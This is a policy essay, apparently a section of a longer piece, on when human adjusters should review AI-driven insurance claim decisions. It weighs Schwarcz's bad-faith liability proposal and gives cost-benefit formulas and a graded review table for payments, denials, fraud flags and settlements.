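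*Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in various scenarios, particularly when the algorithm offered a practical advantage. The scenarios ranged from winning a coffee shop gift certificate to receiving a large traffic fine, according to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*. But Schwarcz cites an experiment by Fine and colleagues in which people saw judges' decisions as less legitimate, fair and trustworthy the more AI contributed to them.

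Even the studies closest to insurance may not measure whether claimants feel heard, which matters to them. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviews experiments on decisions such as hiring, loans and car insurance pricing. One of these experiments, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), included insurance pricing and had participants rate imaginary decisions by computer. It left out a question about whether people had been able to express their views and feelings, because the question was hard to interpret in an imaginary case and too specific to dealings with humans.

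Research on injured people gives some reason to think the claims process affects their health. Elbers, Collie and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in perceived fairness and health outcomes in two injury compensation systems*, note that going through a compensation process after a car crash is consistently associated with worse health, though the reasons are unclear. *Traumatic injury and perceived injustice* links a sense of injustice to greater pain and disability, and lists insurers among the frequent sources of that feeling. But it found no distinct link between compensation and perceived injustice, and severe pain may make people feel wronged.

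The research on perceptions also creates a problem for Schwarcz. He cites an experiment in which AI responses made people feel heard, though less so when they carried an AI label. The homeowner's letter has a person's name at the bottom, so she may believe that someone considered her claim. If only feelings mattered, it would be better to hide from her that the adjuster had merely rubber-stamped the decision than to tell her it was automated.

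His argument about dignity avoids that conclusion, because it counts the homeowner as harmed even if she never finds out that nobody considered her claim. This is a moral position that experiments can't settle. It is persuasive in her case, since the insurer used an employee's name to suggest that someone had considered her claim.

### Objections to Schwarcz's proposal

If customers value human review, competition might provide it without help from the courts. Some insurers could charge more for a guaranteed adjuster and others could sell cheaper automated cover. Schwarcz replies that buyers can't easily compare claims handling and find it hard to imagine a future claim. He also thinks that automated refusals damage trust in the whole industry, so an insurer that saves money with them bears only part of the harm. Distrustful people may buy too little cover or pursue hopeless disputes.

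The KPMG survey partly supports the market argument. Of those surveyed, 36% said they would accept fully automated claims handling in return for cheaper cover. Among people aged 18 to 24, 66% said they would pay more for guaranteed human involvement, compared with 31% of those over 65. Customers evidently differ, and many say they value good claims handling even before they need it. But respondents didn't have to pay for what they said they wanted, and a customer who did pay extra couldn't tell how long her adjuster had spent on the claim. Schwarcz's point about information therefore holds even if he underestimates how much customers care.

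He also observes that no insurer seems to advertise lower prices in return for fully automated decisions, and takes this as a sign that customers wouldn't want the trade. It could equally be that insurers don't want to draw attention to their automation, or that they want to keep the savings.

Schwarcz accepts that his proposal could raise premiums, and says there is reasonably clear evidence that bad faith law in general does. He thinks fairer treatment and greater trust may be worth higher premiums. Paying adjusters to review decisions needn't cost much. If an insurer with 100,000 home policies makes 2,000 adverse decisions a year, and each needs half an hour from an adjuster who costs $60 an hour, the reviews would cost $60,000 a year, or 60 cents a policy. Site visits would cost much more, and so might lawsuits.

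Class actions are the more serious financial risk. Ordinary bad faith cases depend on the facts of each claim, which makes it hard for many claimants to sue together. But whether reviewers had any authority to disagree is the same question for everyone whose claim went through the same system. If a poor process were enough to win, thousands of people whose claims were correctly refused could join. The milder version of the proposal would reduce this risk, because each claimant would presumably still need to prove that the insurer owed them money.

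Schwarcz hopes insurers will limit the cost by automating full payments and keeping careful review for refusals and reductions, "as Lemonade reportedly does". But Lemonade's filing describes a chatbot that declines claims and people who in many cases review an incident before the company approves payment, which doesn't fit that example well. The chatbot may decline only obvious cases, such as losses below the deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder bears), but the filing gives no breakdown of declined claims.

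Schwarcz's reply on accuracy is his weakest. He acknowledges that AI may often decide claims more reliably than people, and cites the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. He suggests that liability might encourage insurers to find better ways to combine the two. But he doesn't say how many additional wrong decisions he would accept in exchange for a fairer process.

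The vagueness of "meaningful human review" could also lead to long and unpredictable lawsuits, and insurers with good processes might settle to avoid them. Schwarcz expects courts to start with the extreme cases and develop clearer rules over time, as they have for other questions of reasonableness. That is plausible, but it will be slow. The Cigna plaintiffs sued in July 2023 and their trial is due in November 2027, by which time an insurer may have replaced its software several times.

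His proposal also can't help the more than 150 million Americans with employer health plans under ERISA, because that law blocks state bad faith claims. It would mainly apply to home, motor and other property and liability cover, individual health policies, and life and disability cover bought outside work. The clearest evidence of automated refusals comes from health insurance, much of which the proposal wouldn't apply to.

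### What a review is worth

The error rate and catch rate also help to show whether a review is worth its cost. Leaving aside false overrides, it is worthwhile if:

**error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the review**

Suppose 5% of the refusals the software recommends are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of these errors, and each error costs a homeowner $4,000. A review is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $4,000, or $160. If better software reduces the error rate to 0.5%, the value falls to $16. If an adjuster costs $60 an hour, it is worth spending up to 160 minutes on each file at the higher error rate, but only up to 16 minutes at the lower one.

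The homeowner bears the $4,000 loss. Because an insurer can gain from wrongful refusals, it can't be left to do this calculation on its own.

The $16 estimate is probably too high, because people tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the review would be worth $10.

Reviewers also overturn some correct refusals, and other policyholders pay for that. If reviewers overturn 1% of correct refusals, at $4,000 each, these mistakes cost about $38 per file with the older software, leaving a net benefit of $122. With the better software, they cost about $40, so each review produces a net loss of roughly $24, before the adjuster's pay.

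Some claims can still need careful review even when the average error rate is low. Suppose the better software makes 50 errors in 10,000 refusals. If 41 of them are among the 1,000 refusals that depend on a disputed fact, the error rate in that group is 4.1%, and a review with an 80% catch rate is worth about $131. For the other 9,000, the error rate is 0.1% and the same review is worth $3.20. An insurer that knows which claims its software handles badly can therefore concentrate its adjusters on them.

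Schwarcz's argument about fairness still applies. If the software is wrong about one refusal in 200, the other 199 people still do not get the money they hoped for and may want somebody to hear them out. A ten-minute phone call before the insurer refuses the claim would cost about $10 in wages. The adjuster could ask what happened, explain the likely result and follow up anything new, without redoing an estimate that is almost certainly right.

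### Review for five kinds of decision

Allianz plans to use AI agents in motor and health claims, with employees taking over "sensitive or very complex cases", according to Reinsurance News. Complexity is a sensible reason to involve a person, but it shouldn't be the only one, because a simple refusal can also be wrong, for instance if the system has misread the date on a plumber's invoice. The level of review should also depend on who loses if the software is wrong and whether they are likely to notice.

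The table shows one reasonable way to grade review.

| Decision | Reviewer's skill | Source evidence | Authority | Time | Batch approval or sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment | General claims knowledge | Claim form, policy and receipts in sampled files | Correct the payment rules | None for most claims | Sampling is enough |
| Partial payment | Knowledge of repairs and the policy | Evidence for each item removed or reduced | Restore any item | Minutes for a price, longer for a disputed fact | Sampling for small price changes only |
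| Denial | Experience with that type of loss | Original documents and the claimant's account | Pay the claim | As long as the disputed fact needs | Batch approval only if one undisputed fact decides every claim |
| Fraud referral | Training in investigation | The reason for the flag and the documents behind it | Clear the flag and release payment | A short check within a day or two | Neither is enough |
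| Large injury settlement | Senior adjuster with medical and legal advice | Medical records, not just a summary | Settle, or get approval before the deadline | Hours, and again when new records arrive | Neither is enough |

Full payments are the best candidates for automation, because claimants get what they asked for and get it sooner. On a $250 claim for spoiled food, with the same 5% error rate and 80% catch rate, a review is worth at most $10. In Allianz's Project Nemo, a person still decides each spoiled-food claim, though most are for 500 Australian dollars or less. This review may help Allianz learn how the system behaves, but it probably does little for claimants whose claims are approved.

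A sample of full payments should include claims where the policyholder asked for too little. A homeowner might not realise that her policy also covers a matching floor or a few nights in a hotel. If the insurer pays everything on her form, its records will show a claim paid in full even though she is still out of pocket.

Partial payments look like approvals, so they usually get less attention than they need. In the kitchen claim, an adjuster doesn't need to check a $30 difference in the price of paint if the insurer samples its prices and corrects mistakes that customers report. The $13,600 for the cabinets depends on when the leak began, so it needs the same review as a denial. A dollar threshold would be easier to run, but it would miss a $300 reduction that leaves a poor family without a working cooker.

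Batch approval could work for refusing 200 claims for losses that occurred after the policies expired, as long as the claimants could easily show that a premium payment had gone missing. It wouldn't work for 200 findings of long-term seepage in different kitchens.

For food spoilage claims, Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced handlers and trains staff to challenge AI recommendations. This means a person reviews the decisions where an error would hurt the claimant. The company doesn't report how often those handlers disagree with the software, so the quality of their review is unknown.

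Insurers should also separate refusals from routine messages. Canadian Underwriter's *Blending AI and the human touch* (2025) describes an insurer that uses ChatGPT to draft nearly all of its 50,000 daily claims emails, which employees then review and personalise. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 830 hours a day, or about 100 people working eight-hour shifts. A note saying when the plumber will arrive hardly needs checking, and leaving such notes unreviewed would give employees more time to check a letter refusing $13,600.

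A fraud referral delays payment, and a review at the end comes too late to prevent that. If a model flags 500 claims and 100 of them turn out to be fraudulent, the other 400 claimants wait for their money under suspicion. Lemonade said in 2021 that its human investigators reviewed claims that facial recognition had flagged as coming from one person under different names. An investigator can quickly compare two photographs and release a claim that was matched by mistake, but only if the insurer prioritizes that check over the full investigation.

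Large injury settlements justify the most review time. If a typical error is $200,000 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, each review is worth $800 on average even when only 0.5% of settlements contain an error. The person negotiating also has to judge how a jury might respond to this claimant and whether the policyholder could face a judgment above the policy limit. Reviewing a sample of settlements can show that an insurer's valuations are sound on average, but it won't help a policyholder whose insurer missed the deadline to settle.

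### Choices made before the adjuster opens the file

Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a medical billing company, told TechTarget that health insurers are technically right when they say AI never denies care, but that technology determines which cases enter the "denial risk pathway". Software approves requests it rates as low-risk and sends the rest to clinicians, who may look closely at those cases without seeing the ones the software approved.

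The same thing can happen with home claims. Suppose careful adjusters find a valid reason to reduce 20% of the claims they examine closely. The model sends them 100 claims from 1,000 customers in one town and 300 from 1,000 customers in another. They reduce 20 claims in the first town and 60 in the second. Every reduction may be correct, but customers in the second town are three times as likely to have a claim reduced, even if the claims in the two towns are equally sound.

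An adjuster working through those files can't see the imbalance. To detect it, the insurer would have to review a random sample of unflagged claims just as closely and compare the results. Sutter asks health insurers for similar data, including approval, denial and reversal rates for requests that the software did and didn't route to further review. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) argues that a biased language model applies its bias to every claim it processes, whereas a prejudiced adjuster may affect a limited number of customers now and then.

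Prompts to adjusters can also push decisions in one direction. Allianz says Insurance Copilot, its tool for motor claims, flags factors that adjusters might miss, which reduces the risk of overpayment. The adjuster still verifies the information and makes the final decision. But if such a tool flagged only reasons to pay less, even conscientious adjusters would correct more overpayments than underpayments.

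Summaries affect what the reviewer knows. In Project Nemo, separate AI agents check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud and work out a payment, and an "audit agent" then summarises their decisions for the human reviewer. Allianz says the process takes less than five minutes from the customer's report to the final human review. A summary is adequate for a claim for $250 worth of food lost after a storm that weather records confirm. Allianz is exploring the same approach for simple motor claims and property damage assessments, where an omission from the summary could matter much more.

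For those claims, the reviewer should see the original evidence on any point that decides the result. That doesn't have to mean rereading everything. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, developed a method for choosing which parts of a complex judgement to send to a person when AI has already assessed them all. In its simplest form, with a linear model, the value of asking a person about one factor is:

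**value = (effect on the outcome)² × variation in human judgement that the AI's assessment doesn't explain**

In the kitchen claim, the age of the leak changes the payment by $13,600. If the photographs leave a 30% chance that the leak was recent, the unexplained variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and the value of asking about the leak's age is 0.21 × 13,600², or about 39 million squared dollars. If the AI's price for the cabinet doors is typically within $200 of an adjuster's, the value of asking about the price is about 200², or 40,000. The adjuster should therefore phone the plumber before checking any prices.

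Tan and colleagues tested the method on reviews of 3,408 research papers. Human judgements on three of ten aspects, combined with AI assessments of all ten, predicted reviewers' overall scores almost as well as human judgements on all ten. The human judgements came from a language model's reading of existing reviews, so the results are probably better than an insurer could expect. The researchers would leave the final decision to a person.

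Their formula does not count a consistent error. If a model undervalues every repair by exactly 20%, its figures predict an adjuster's figures perfectly, leaving no unexplained variation that would call for human review. The insurer could correct the bias by dividing every estimate by 0.8, but it would first have to discover the bias by having adjusters value a sample of repairs without seeing the model's figures.
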